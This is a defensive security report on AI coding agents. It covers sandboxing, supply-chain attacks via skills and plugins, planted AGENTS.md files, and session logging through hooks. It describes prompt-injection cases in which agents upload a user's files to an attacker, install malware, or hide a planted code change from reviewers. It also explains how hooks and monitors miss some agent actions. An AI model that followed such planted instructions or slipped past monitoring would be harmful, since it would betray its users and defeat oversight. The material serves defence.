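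Anthropic describes the reduction as safe, but it counted only prompts, not the attacks or mistakes that the sandbox prevented. It doesn't say how many users or sessions the figure covers, and its own staff may work differently from its customers. A team that depends on Docker or on many outside services would probably see a smaller drop. The agent also runs as many commands as before, so security staff have as much to review. The remaining prompts are mostly requests to cross the sandbox's boundary and deserve more attention than the old ones, but Anthropic has published no data on whether they get it.

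### Process sandbox, gVisor and virtual machine

A process sandbox shares the developer's kernel with everything it confines, so a flaw in that kernel could let a command out. Anthropic uses stronger separation in two other products:

| | gVisor container | Process sandbox | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Code execution in claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
| Runs on | Anthropic's servers | The developer's machine | The user's machine |
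| Separation | A layer between programs and the server's kernel | Operating system rules on a shared kernel | A separate kernel and file system |
| Cost of starting | Starting a container | Very low | Booting a whole system |
| Files the agent can damage | Temporary files, deleted after the session | The project folder | The folders the user has shared |
| User has to understand commands | No | Yes | No |

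gVisor handles most of a program's requests itself instead of passing them to the real kernel. In claude.ai, it protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers apart. The agent never touches the user's computer, so it can't do much damage there, but it can't work on a local project either.

Anthropic matched the other two to their users. A developer can usually tell what a command does and judge a request to leave the sandbox. Many of Cowork's users can't, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgment. Cowork's virtual machine can access only the folders the user has chosen, and credentials stay outside it. Users can also let the agent edit files in a folder without letting it delete them, a distinction that an ordinary write permission doesn't make.

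At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure during startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left only the code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when it was updated, and sometimes had to talk to other programs on the computer. Anthropic thinks moving the loop barely weakened security, since the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That seems fair, but Anthropic had also praised the original design because no process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, unlike in Claude Code, where a tired user can let a command run outside the sandbox. With the loop outside, that advantage seems less certain.

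A virtual machine used for coding also needs its own copy of the project's tools, which was part of Wiesen's objection to Windows Sandbox. Willison's prototypes suggest that this inconvenience is shrinking. In them, Claude Code, Codex or another agent runs on a Mac as usual but sends its commands to a small Linux virtual machine that can access only the folders the developer has shared. The simplest of the three versions takes two commands to start. Because the agent stays outside the virtual machine, it also cannot modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and Willison finds this boundary easier to audit.

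### Failures that Anthropic reported

Willison, who often complains that sandbox makers describe their sandboxes in too little detail to be trusted, praised Anthropic's post for its detail. The post describes several failures, none of which involved an attacker breaking the underlying isolation.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the developer had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project whose settings defined a hook. Claude Code read those settings and ran the hook at startup, before showing the prompt to trust the folder. Anthropic now delays reading and running a project's configuration until the developer accepts that prompt.

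Data also left Cowork through a permitted address. Cowork needs Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models, so the allowlist included it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's session token.

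An allowlist grants more access than it appears to. Anthropic now recommends treating each permitted domain as permission to use every function available there, including uploads to other people's accounts. This makes choosing domains much harder, since almost any useful service lets its users store data.

The third failure affected security staff. Companies considering Cowork asked why their EDR software could not see inside it. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the EDR software, which could see only a single opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that chooses stronger isolation may therefore need another source of records.

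Anthropic found that the established components, such as gVisor, seccomp and the software that runs the virtual machines, held up, but the proxy it had written itself failed. This is one company's experience over two years, but it is a reason to look hardest at the newest parts of any sandbox, which are often the proxy and the rules that decide what may run outside the sandbox.

### A sandbox with its own identity and logs

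Some agents keep running between requests, unattended for most of the day. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes how OpenAI combines the Codex sandbox with other controls for such agents. Trusted services outside the agent manage it, a reviewing model checks some of its requests, and monitoring records its activity. The agent also has its own identity, so a service can tell its requests from the developer's, which a sandbox alone doesn't make possible.

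OpenAI's Agents API, a service for companies that build their own agents, keeps a company's main key outside the environment where the agent works. The environment gets a different key, which it can use only to connect to the service. OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read this second key, so the design limits what someone could do with it if it leaked.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Codex settings that OpenAI's own developers cannot override. Codex has to run in a sandbox, either read-only or with writing limited to approved folders. The network policy permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The computer's protected key store holds the login credentials, and developers can log in only through the company's workspace.

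A reviewing model assesses each Codex request to act outside the sandbox. It can approve low-risk requests, but approves high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Actions inside the sandbox run without review.

OpenAI lets some routine commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that view proposed code changes on GitHub or read logs from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers. Its sample allowlist also covers every address under openai.com, which is broad by Anthropic's reasoning about permitted domains.

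Codex also records requests, approvals, tool results and the proxy's decisions. If the EDR flags something unusual, another AI agent compares the alert with these records and passes its analysis to the security team. The records include the developer's original request, which the EDR doesn't have.

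## Controlling the servers, skills and configuration an agent loads

A sandbox for shell commands does not cover local MCP servers or Claude Code's hooks. These programs come with something the developer installed or downloaded, and some start before the model has done anything. To limit them, a company has to control what the agent loads.

### The case for control before anything runs

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report from a company that sells controls for agent add-ons, argues that plugins and skills are in effect applications. As soon as an agent loads a plugin, the plugin has the employee's access to files, internal systems and production. An attacker therefore only needs to get a plugin onto the machine. A script can copy a credential long before an analyst opens the alert.

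Companies often vet ordinary applications before employees install them, but agent add-ons mostly come from open community marketplaces. According to Snyk, another security vendor, anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub, a registry for the OpenClaw agent, if they had a text file and a GitHub account at least a week old. Nobody reviewed the skill or signed its code.

Attackers already distribute malicious code disguised as skills and MCP servers. The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. These appeared over 600 times in public registries. In a separate campaign, an attacker had been publishing fake "improved" copies of popular skills, which contained malware, since July 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR counted 487 public repositories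 still carrying the malware in late November. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of other repositories), and 20 were real developers' projects that the attacker had altered with a stolen GitHub token. Neither company's count measures how many developers ran the malicious code.

Checking an add-on once, at installation, isn't enough. One of the fake skills was still listed on skills.sh, a public registry, with pass marks from three security audits. The security company Zenity also found skills there that were harmless while they gathered installs, before attackers added instructions to steal credentials. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports 1.7 million installs for one family of these skills, though Zenity cautions that this is the number of downloads, not victims.

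### Which parts run code and which steer the model

Some of what an agent loads runs as a program, and some is only text that influences the model:

| | Runs code on the developer's machine | Steers the model |
|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | Yes, the harness starts it as a process | Yes, through tool descriptions and results |
| Remote MCP server | No, it runs elsewhere | Yes, in the same way |
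| Skill | Sometimes, through its scripts or commands that run as it loads | Yes |
| Plugin | Yes, if it contains hooks or local servers | Yes, if it contains skills |
| Instruction file | No | Yes |
| Hook | Yes | Sometimes, through its output |
| Project settings and environment variables | Indirectly, by defining hooks and servers or changing which program starts | Rarely |

Skills can run code, which is easy to miss because a skill looks like a page of advice. Olejnik points out in *Supply-chain risk of agentic AI* that shell instructions in a skill can run before the model reasons about anything. When that happens, even a well-trained model can't refuse, because it hasn't yet seen the text.

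Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. Some determine where the system looks for programs or what a language such as Python loads first. A project that sets these variables can therefore run code without containing anything that looks like a hook.

An instruction file strongly influences the model, even though it runs no code. Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) explains that Codex loads AGENTS.md before any work begins, keeps it for the whole session and treats it as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a compromised software library wrote its own AGENTS.md when it detected Codex. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program the agent was working on and to leave the change out of the agent's summary for reviewers. The library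 was already running code on the machine, so it could have done other damage directly, but a reviewer would be less likely to suspect a change that arrived as part of the agent's own work.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Xu, 2026) tested this kind of influence more broadly, with 155 attack cases across 47 tasks. In each case the user asks for something harmless, and the danger comes from a skill, a local file or the agent's environment. The attacks consistently produced unsafe behaviour, but the pattern of failures varied with the combination of model and harness, so a company can't assume that a result for one agent holds for another.

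Ordinary project text can steer a model too. In July, The Hacker News (2026) described an attack through a README, the introductory file found in nearly every repository. Anthropic had shipped three patches in six months against attacks through configuration files, but a README doesn't trigger Claude Code's prompt asking whether to trust the folder. No company can approve every README in advance, so controlling what an agent loads can cover only part of what it reads.

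### The count of 925 hijacked skills

AIR states that 925 skills already in use were hijacked, affecting 134,000 agents. The figures come from SkillJacking, the company's own earlier research, in which somebody took over the repositories behind the skills. AIR's summary of that research does not explain how the skills and agents were counted, or make clear whether criminals hijacked the skills or AIR showed that it could be done.

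The totals average about 145 agents per skill, which is believable for skills that people use. But an "agent" could mean a person, a computer, an installation or a download. If it means a download, one developer with two laptops and a few reinstalls would count several times.

AIR's description of an earlier experiment is another reason to be cautious about its claim that 134,000 were "affected". The company built a harmless test skill, got it into a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. AIR now describes this as having "seized control of over 26,000 agents". The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents and collected only the user's email address. A real attacker could have done far more, but AIR's phrase describes what was possible, not what happened. The word "affected" may also describe only what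 was possible.

The test seems sound. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's route into the marketplace through its GitHub records, including the request to add it and the review. The skill told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web page, which AIR changed after the review. Every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill safe because they examined only the package, not the pages it linked to.

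Until AIR publishes its method, the 134,000 figure is best treated as a vendor's estimate of exposure, not as evidence that 134,000 machines ran an attacker's code.

### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces protect against hijacked repositories by pinning each plugin to a specific version. Git, the system that stores most projects' history, identifies each saved version by a commit hash, a 40-character string computed from the contents. A reviewer checks one version of a plugin, and the marketplace records its hash. The agent should then install that version even if the repository later changes.

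AIR's researchers found that four popular agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked what they received. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could exploit the way Git looks up names to make the agent fetch different code. The agent then reported a normal installation at the pinned version. In Gemini CLI's variant of the problem, the agent fetched the right version but could install another.

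AIR calls this a "zero-click" attack because the agent automatically installs the replacement for a plugin the developer already has. The attacker must first control the plugin's repository, either as a dishonest maintainer or by taking it over. The millions of agents in AIR's headline were vulnerable, but not necessarily attacked.

The repair is small. After fetching the plugin, the agent computes which version it actually has and stops if that differs from the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, gave the vendors' responses as of 21 September:

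| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix from Microsoft yet |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), from early October, lists the same versions of Claude Code and Codex. A developer on an older version is still exposed even if the marketplace makes no mistakes, because the faulty step happens inside the agent. A marketplace can block the main variant by accepting only plugins hosted on services that reject the misleading names, in practice GitHub, but this does not protect Gemini CLI.

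AIR describes Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, but that is hard to reconcile with AIR's earlier work on hijacked skills. Plugin4Shell is still the most useful of the three cases for a company's security staff, because it affected careful customers who had reviewed and pinned their plugins.

### A planted instruction file

The second case began with a real alert, when Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents, blocked a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a package already known to be malicious. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes the file as plain text disguised as engineering notes. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that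 the file was 13 KB long and, near the end, presented the installation as setup to complete before the user's task.

Nobody knows how the customer's file got there. Forever showed that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose its name and contents, but the customer's file may have arrived some other way. Records of which program wrote it might have shown how it arrived.

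The researchers then ran the original file in an isolated virtual machine, where Codex fetched and ran the malicious package. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code followed a similar file in about half, according to *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026). These rates come from Forever, and nobody has checked them independently, as *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes. They probably depend on the settings, since Codex by default gives its commands no network access. Even so, half is a very high rate for an attack that takes little effort to repeat.

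About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there. The customers are companies, so "half" may include firms where one employee did this once. People can easily fall into the habit, for example when they want help with a spreadsheet they just downloaded.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. The package is gone from npm, the public registry that hosted it, but another package could use the same method. Cornelißen reports that since September Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md, which makes it easier to influence with the same file.

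A harness could ask the user before following an instruction file that came from the web, or ignore instruction files in Downloads altogether. Forever explains that operating systems already require the user's approval before running a downloaded program, so "nothing to patch" goes too far. Until a vendor adds such a safeguard, the advice in David (2026), *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, not to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder you don't control is sensible.

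### Code that runs before the first prompt

The third case needs no cooperation from the model. *Before the first prompt* (August 2026), by Datadog Security Labs, a monitoring vendor's research group, examined what happens after a developer agrees to trust a project but before they type anything. Codex had already closed the obvious route through hooks. Since version 0.122.0 it has ignored hooks in untrusted projects, and since 0.129.0 it has skipped any hook outside managed configuration until the user has reviewed its exact definition. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

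The researchers therefore looked for a way to get the same result without a hook, and found one in each product. In Codex, a project can define a local MCP server, which Codex starts as soon as the developer opens the trusted project, even if nobody uses the server. In Claude Code, a project's settings can change the session's environment variables. Claude Code runs Git at startup to learn about the repository, and Datadog's test project used such a setting to make it run a program from the project instead. That program called the real Git, so the session continued normally.

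Neither route needed a response from the model or approval for a shell command. The harness starts both programs itself, so a sandbox for the model's commands would not contain them.

Datadog reports no fix for either route. Both routes use documented features, and both products tell developers to open only repositories they trust. Anthropic's earlier fix to the trust prompt doesn't stop this code, which runs after the developer accepts the prompt.

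Developers have few good ways to decide whether to trust a project. Microsoft has described a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, supposedly as part of a job interview. A developer who receives such a project as a take-home test has a strong reason to click "trust". Google Cloud describes a real project-settings file that fetches and runs outside code when somebody opens the folder in an editor, and links the file to a known group of attackers.

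Vendors do patch some flaws of this type. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* covers a related problem that Manifold Security found in project folders. Claude Code, Cursor and Goose had patches by the time Manifold published, but Codex and three other agents were still vulnerable. A second method still worked in Claude Code after the first patch. That attack works only if the project arrives as a folder, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive, because an ordinary Git download doesn't include the harmful part.

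### Four defences against the three cases

Companies have four main ways to control what their agents load. The table shows how each would have done against the three cases:

| | Plugin4Shell | Planted AGENTS.md | Code before the first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | No, but it shows which agents need the update | Only if it covers Downloads and someone acts in time | No |
| Pinning with verification | Yes | No | Only for changes to a project already reviewed |
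| Approved list | Only if the company hosts its own copies | No, unless it also covers software packages | Codex route only |
| Write protection | No | Partly | No |

An inventory lists every server, skill, plugin, hook and instruction file that each agent loads, along with the agent's version. It blocks nothing by itself, but it is the place to start because a company can't pin or approve things it doesn't know about. Hyrax (2026), a vendor, cites a Snyk scan of 10,000 environments that found one environment running 80 MCP servers, each with its own standing credential. An inventory that covers only installed add-ons would miss much of the danger in the second and third cases, where the harmful file sits in an ordinary folder or a freshly downloaded project. Datadog publishes a search for common configuration settings in a project but warns that an empty result doesn't prove the project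 is safe.

Pinning with verification would have stopped Plugin4Shell, because the flaw was that pins were not verified. Some plugins are not pinned at all. In August 2026, Red Hat (2026) described Claude Code plugin updates with neither a pinned version nor a content hash, so a user who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was in the repository at the time.

A company can also check add-ons outside the agent. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a script that computes a hash for each of the 60 skills, plugins and local MCP packages on the authors' main agent machine. Every night, the script compares these hashes with the recorded ones, which takes about six seconds, and sends an alert listing any changed files. It does not accept a changed add-on for 14 days unless somebody gives a written reason. The delay gives other people time to discover a malicious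 update.

The script gave the right result in all ten of their test cases, including a one-line change to a skill's instructions and a file altered without changing its size or date. The test was small, since three of the ten cases were a deleted skill, a harmless new one and no change at all, and the people who wrote the script also designed the test. But detecting changes with hashes is well understood, so there is little reason to expect worse results elsewhere. The greater weakness is that a nightly check can come hours after a changed plugin has run its code, whereas the repair in Claude Code and Codex compares versions during installation.

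A hash only shows whether something has changed. If a skill is malicious from the start, the pin preserves the malicious version. AIR's test skill would also have kept its hash, because the company changed only the web page behind the link. Similarly, Codex's review of hooks covers a hook's definition but not the contents of the script it names, so somebody can change the script without triggering a new review.

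The first check therefore has to use an approved list. Administrators decide which servers and plugins are acceptable, and the harness refuses the rest. Claude Code's managed settings can restrict MCP servers and plugin marketplaces and can turn off hooks that the company didn't supply. Codex lets administrators set a list of permitted MCP servers. Such a list could have stopped Datadog's Codex test if it identified each server by the program it runs, since a project can give its server any name. It would not have stopped the Claude Code test, because that project changed an environment variable and added no server.

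In Plugin4Shell, the attacker replaced a plugin that an approved list would have included. The attack depends on control of the plugin's repository, so a company could avoid it by copying reviewed plugins into a repository that it controls. AIR has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a marketplace that it describes as unaffected, but the reasoning holds for a marketplace that a company runs itself.

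Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list, and scanners help only a little. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran NVIDIA's open-source scanner over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 serious findings and found nothing malicious. Of these findings, 269 were false alarms, such as a skill that quotes an attack to warn the agent about it. The scanner did block nine of the ten malicious skills they planted. It is useful as a first filter for a small team willing to read the results, but people at a company with thousands of skills would soon stop reading them.

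Write protection prevents the agent, and the programs it starts, from changing files that will guide later sessions. Codex already keeps its project settings folder read-only inside the sandbox. Extending this to AGENTS.md would stop a library like the one in NVIDIA's test from changing that file, as long as the library runs inside the sandbox. In Forever's case, the planted file made the agent rewrite its own configuration and then install malware or give away a login token. Write protection would have blocked the rewriting, but it would not have kept the file out of Downloads, because a browser runs outside the agent's sandbox. The model could also still have followed the file's other instructions.

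None of the four would have stopped Datadog's Claude Code test on a newly downloaded project. Datadog observes that a reviewer has to find every hiding place, because an attacker needs only one. It advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. A disposable environment is a nuisance for a quick look at someone's code, but it limits the damage even when the reviewer has missed something.

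## Recording sessions through the agent's own logs and hooks

When a malicious skill or project gets past a reviewer, security staff have to work out what the agent did and what led to it. EDR can help them see what the agent did, but it doesn't record the developer's request.

The harness is the only place where the prompt, the model's stated reasons and the tool call appear together. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its *Hooks* documentation lists separate events for the user's prompt, the model's reasoning and each tool call, all with the same conversation ID. Suppose an agent opens the project's .env file while repairing the search bug. The prompt shows that the developer never mentioned the file, and the reasoning may show that the model was looking for the database's address or following a sentence in a README. A stated reason isn't proof, because a model can give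 a wrong account of its own behaviour, but an analyst can use it to decide where to look next.

A company can collect these records in four ways:

| | When the record arrives | Can it block an action? | Does it include the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session file | During the session, with some delay | No | Yes |
| Hook | Before or after each step | Yes, if it runs before the step | Yes, if the company collects that event |
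| OpenTelemetry export | In batches, every five seconds by default in Claude Code | No | Only if the company turns this on |
| Gateway | As each request passes through | Yes, by refusing to forward it | Yes for model requests, no for MCP calls |

### Session files

Claude Code saves each session in the developer's home directory, including the prompts, the model's replies and its tool calls. It does this by default, so an investigator may find a detailed record on a machine where nobody set up monitoring.

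Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days by default, though a company can change the period in managed settings. Anthropic warns that the file format is internal and changes between versions, so any release can break a program that reads the files. In Cursor, session files exist only if transcripts are turned on. Because the files belong to the developer's account, a command that the agent runs can usually alter or delete them.

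### Hooks

Before Claude Code runs the tests for the search repair, it can start a hook that receives a description of the tool call. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists the contents: the session and prompt IDs, the current folder, the permission mode, the tool's name, the full command and the location of the session file. Another hook can run after the command and record the result.

Claude Code has more than 30 hook events, and many have nothing to do with tool calls. One occurs whenever Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file, so a hook that logs this event would record the loading of a file planted in the Downloads folder. Another occurs when a configuration file changes during a session. Developers can't turn off hooks that the company sets in managed settings.

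If a hook crashes or takes too long, Claude Code by default continues as if the hook had not blocked the action, which is called failing open. Since version 2.1.295, a company can make a failed hook block the action instead, and Cursor has a similar option. It is also easy to mistakenly write a hook that never blocks anything. Unix programs normally report failure with exit code 1, but Claude Code blocks the tool call only if the hook returns exit code 2 or prints a refusal in the expected format.

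### OpenTelemetry export

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for sending records from a program to a monitoring system. Claude Code can use it to report each prompt, model request, permission decision and tool result. All events that follow a prompt carry that prompt's ID, so one search returns everything the agent did in response. The permission events show whether a setting, a hook or the developer allowed the action, and whether the developer chose "don't ask again". A company could use these events to see how often its developers refuse an action.

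Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that the export is off until somebody configures it, and that by default it then omits the text of prompts and replies and the details of tool calls. For the search repair, it would show that the agent ran a shell command successfully, but not which command. A company has to turn on each kind of detail separately, and no setting adds the model's extended thinking.

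A project's own settings can't send these records to a different server, but they can turn off the export unless the company has locked that setting too. Locking it matters for unfamiliar projects, where the records would be most useful.

Codex has a similar export. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Observability* (2026), the first event of a session lists the approval policy, the sandbox configuration and the connected MCP servers. Later events include permission decisions and an excerpt of each tool's output. Codex also hides the text of prompts by default.

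### Gateways

A gateway is a server between the agent and the model provider, or between the agent and its MCP servers. Since the harness resends the conversation with each request, a model gateway receives the developer's prompts, the tool calls the model proposes and the output of earlier calls. An MCP gateway receives only the calls to the servers behind it and the results of those calls.

A gateway usually runs on a different machine from the developer's, so an agent can't edit the gateway's records. A gateway can also identify people reliably. When developers sign in through Anthropic's own gateway, Claude Code adds their company email address and groups to the events it exports. Without a gateway, a session that uses a plain API key has no account name unless the company adds one.

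But a gateway covers only the traffic that people send through it. It misses an agent that connects directly with a personal account, and an MCP gateway misses shell commands and any local server that the company hasn't routed through it. A model gateway also holds whole conversations, including any secrets in them, which makes it an attractive target. The paper on ADR, Uber's own sensor, also argues against gateways.

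### What each agent offers

The table lists the sources that vendors and other writers describe. A product may offer more.

| Agent | Sources | Date of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Session files, hooks, OpenTelemetry export, model gateway | October and November 2026 |
| Cursor | Session files, hooks, MCP gateways from partner companies | September 2026 |
| Codex | Hooks, OpenTelemetry export | April to July 2026 |
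| GitHub Copilot | Hooks, including some that only administrators can change | June 2026 |
| Cline | Hooks, OpenTelemetry export | May 2026 |
| Windsurf | Hooks, in beta | March 2026 |

Codex's export covers metrics, logs and traces, according to Grafana, which makes monitoring software. GitHub runs administrators' hooks on the host machine even when the agent runs in a sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't hide the agent from those hooks. Cline exports events only after someone turns this on. Windsurf warns that its hooks may still change.

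Hooks are the most widely available source, but each vendor has its own event names and fields, so a company whose developers use three agents would probably need three versions of its collector.

### How Elastic records a command

Elastic, which sells search and security software, gave Cursor to hundreds of its developers and then realised that it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a script of about 280 lines that Cursor runs as a hook to create that record. Elastic sells the software that stores and searches the records, but it has published the script.

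A command that runs a project's tests goes through these steps:

1. The model requests the command. Cursor pauses it, starts the script and passes the script a description of the event.
2. The script replies at once that Cursor may go ahead. It does this before it writes anything, so a full disk can't hold up the agent.
3. The script works out whether the agent is running in the editor or in a terminal, picks out the fields that analysts will search and adds one line to that day's log file.
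4. Elastic Agent, a monitoring program that was already on the laptop, reads the new line and sends it to Elasticsearch, the company's search database.
5. An analyst can now find the command, alone or with the rest of its session.

Elastic's sample record includes these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 2026-06-02T09:14:31Z |
| user | adeveloper |
| host | macbook-dev42 |
| ide | cursor-cli |
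| session_id | f3b9... |
| hook_event_name | beforeShellExecution |
| command | npm test -- --watch=false |
| duration | (empty) |

The duration is empty because the command hasn't run yet. A later event records the result. A search for the command could look like this, in Elastic's query language:

```
FROM logs-ai_hooks-*
| WHERE ai_hooks.host == "macbook-dev42"
    AND ai_hooks.command LIKE "npm test*"
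| KEEP @timestamp, ai_hooks.session_id, ai_hooks.command
```

The session ID in the result then leads to the files the agent read and the other commands it ran.

The first version of Elastic's script saved only the user's identity and Cursor's original data. The command was in a different place for each type of event, which made searching difficult. Elastic now copies the important fields to fixed places and keeps the original data as a backup, which also captures any new fields that Cursor adds.

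### What Elastic found

In about two months, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines, or roughly 200 per machine per day. Elastic calls these events tool calls in the title, but the number of tool calls must be lower because a single shell command can produce three events: one before it runs, one after it runs, and one for the completed tool call.

The agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. If the same ratio held in Phantom Labs' sample, each prompt would lead to about 40 file reads in addition to the ten or so shell commands. This is only a rough estimate because the agents and companies differ, but it shows how much activity a count of shell commands leaves out.

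Elastic also found more than 300 MCP servers in use, 86% of them by only one or two people. Its earlier list contained only the servers people remembered to mention. An approved list would require reviewing more than 250 servers with only one or two users each, which is a lot of work for little shared benefit.

Elastic chose not to record prompts, model responses or the contents of files. It told staff what it would collect before the rollout, limited access to a small team, and met no objections to the idea. That is probably a good choice for a first deployment, but it gives up the main advantage of recording at the harness. An analyst with Elastic's records can see that an agent read a credentials file, but still has to ask the developer why. Elastic lists the missing prompt and reasoning among the limits of its approach, although Cursor's hooks now provide both.

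Cursor passes the full text of a file to any hook that runs before the agent reads the file. To leave file contents out of its records, a company that copies Elastic's design needs its script to remove this text from the backup copy of the original data.

The records are also fairly easy to tamper with. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hook, and on a Mac the log file's owner can edit it until Elastic Agent has sent it. A coding agent running under the same account could edit it too. To detect tampering, Elastic looks for machines that are active but have stopped sending events, which can reveal a missing log but not a changed line within one.

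### Checking tool calls against Falco rules

Elastic's script approves every tool call, but Prempti, an experimental open-source project, uses the same kind of hook to decide whether a call may run. It comes from the developers of Falco, a program that checks server activity against rules. The CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, described Prempti in May 2026.

When Claude Code is about to carry out a tool call, Prempti's hook sends the details to Falco on the same machine. Falco compares them with the rules and returns one of three verdicts. "Allow" lets the call proceed, "deny" blocks it and gives the agent a reason, and "ask" leaves the decision to the developer. Rules can refer to the tool's name, the command, the file and the current folder. One that protects the .env file in the search repair might look like this:

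```yaml
- rule: Deny reading env files
  desc: Keep the agent out of files that may hold passwords
  condition: tool.name = "Read" and tool.file_path endswith ".env"
  output: Falco blocked a read of %tool.file_path
  priority: WARNING
  source: coding_agent
  tags: [coding_agent_deny]
```

Claude Code's own permission rules can block the same read. Prempti adds a log of every verdict and a rule language that some security teams already use for their servers. The things its default rules cover include files outside the project, stored credentials, attempts to turn off the sandbox and changes to MCP configuration. CNCF recommends starting in monitor mode, which logs the verdicts without enforcing them, and adjusting the rules before blocking anything. This is sensible because CNCF gives no figures for how often the default rules stop an attack or interrupt ordinary work. Prempti supported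 only Claude Code at its release, and support for Codex was planned.

### What a tool call leaves out

All these records contain only what the harness reports, which is the strongest objection to them. If a test opens the .env file, the records don't show it, just as permission rules don't block it. The rule above matches neither the new test file nor the command that runs it, and Elastic's script would record the run as an ordinary "npm test".

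CNCF likewise says of Prempti that if an agent compiles a program and runs it, Falco receives the two commands but nothing about what the program does. *PermissionRequest Hooks as a Programmatic Policy Engine* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes a similar warning from OpenAI's documentation that the model can get around a hook "by writing its own script to disk". Attackers can benefit from this without knowing anything about hooks, because agents routinely write and run scripts.

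Some activity involves no tool call. In Datadog's two tests, code from the project ran before the developer typed anything, so a hook on tool calls would have recorded nothing. Claude Code's OpenTelemetry export lists the hooks, plugins and MCP servers in each session, which would help with some attacks of this type. It probably would not have helped with Datadog's Claude Code test, which changed an environment variable.

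### Edits that hooks missed

A hook can also miss actions that the harness does report. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, published in October 2026, the developer Markus Eisele describes an experiment with IBM's Bob Shell. Eisele wanted the agent to edit only source code and tests, and wrote a hook to check the location of every edit. The agent made the requested changes and the tests passed, but the hook checked neither edit. This was because the hook was attached to the tool that writes files, and the agent had used another tool that applies changes to them.

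Nothing harmful happened, and Eisele extended the hook to all four editing tools. The hook then blocked an edit it should have allowed, because Bob Shell's data wasn't structured as its documentation described. After Eisele fixed that, shell commands could still change files without passing through the check.

More widely used agents have had the same kind of gap. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* that until version 0.124.0, in April, Codex did not run tool hooks when the agent edited files with its patch tool. Claude Code's Monitor tool can also start shell commands, but before version 2.1.314, a hook set up for the ordinary shell tool did not run for those commands. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin with a few read-only turns in which no hooks run. These gaps come from how vendors and companies set up hooks, not from the model trying to avoid them.

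A company can avoid the simplest version of this mistake by recording every tool, as Elastic does, instead of listing the ones that seem important. It can also compare the project's files before and after a session. A change without a matching record means that a hook missed something or that a command changed the file.

### Why companies start with hooks anyway

Hooks are quick to deploy. Elastic tried its script on one laptop for about six weeks, then sent it to the whole company and had nearly a million events within a week. But Cursor silently ignored the script if the script's path contained a space, and it didn't load the new hooks until developers restarted it, so the deployment looked complete while no records arrived. Cursor's documentation now describes automatic reloading, which should make the restart unnecessary.

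Hooks also provide context that operating system records lack. In Claude Code, a hook receives the same prompt ID that appears in the OpenTelemetry export, so an analyst can trace a command to the prompt behind it if the company records prompts. This is especially useful for investigating an agent's unintentional mistakes, when the analyst usually needs to know what the developer asked for and how the model interpreted it.

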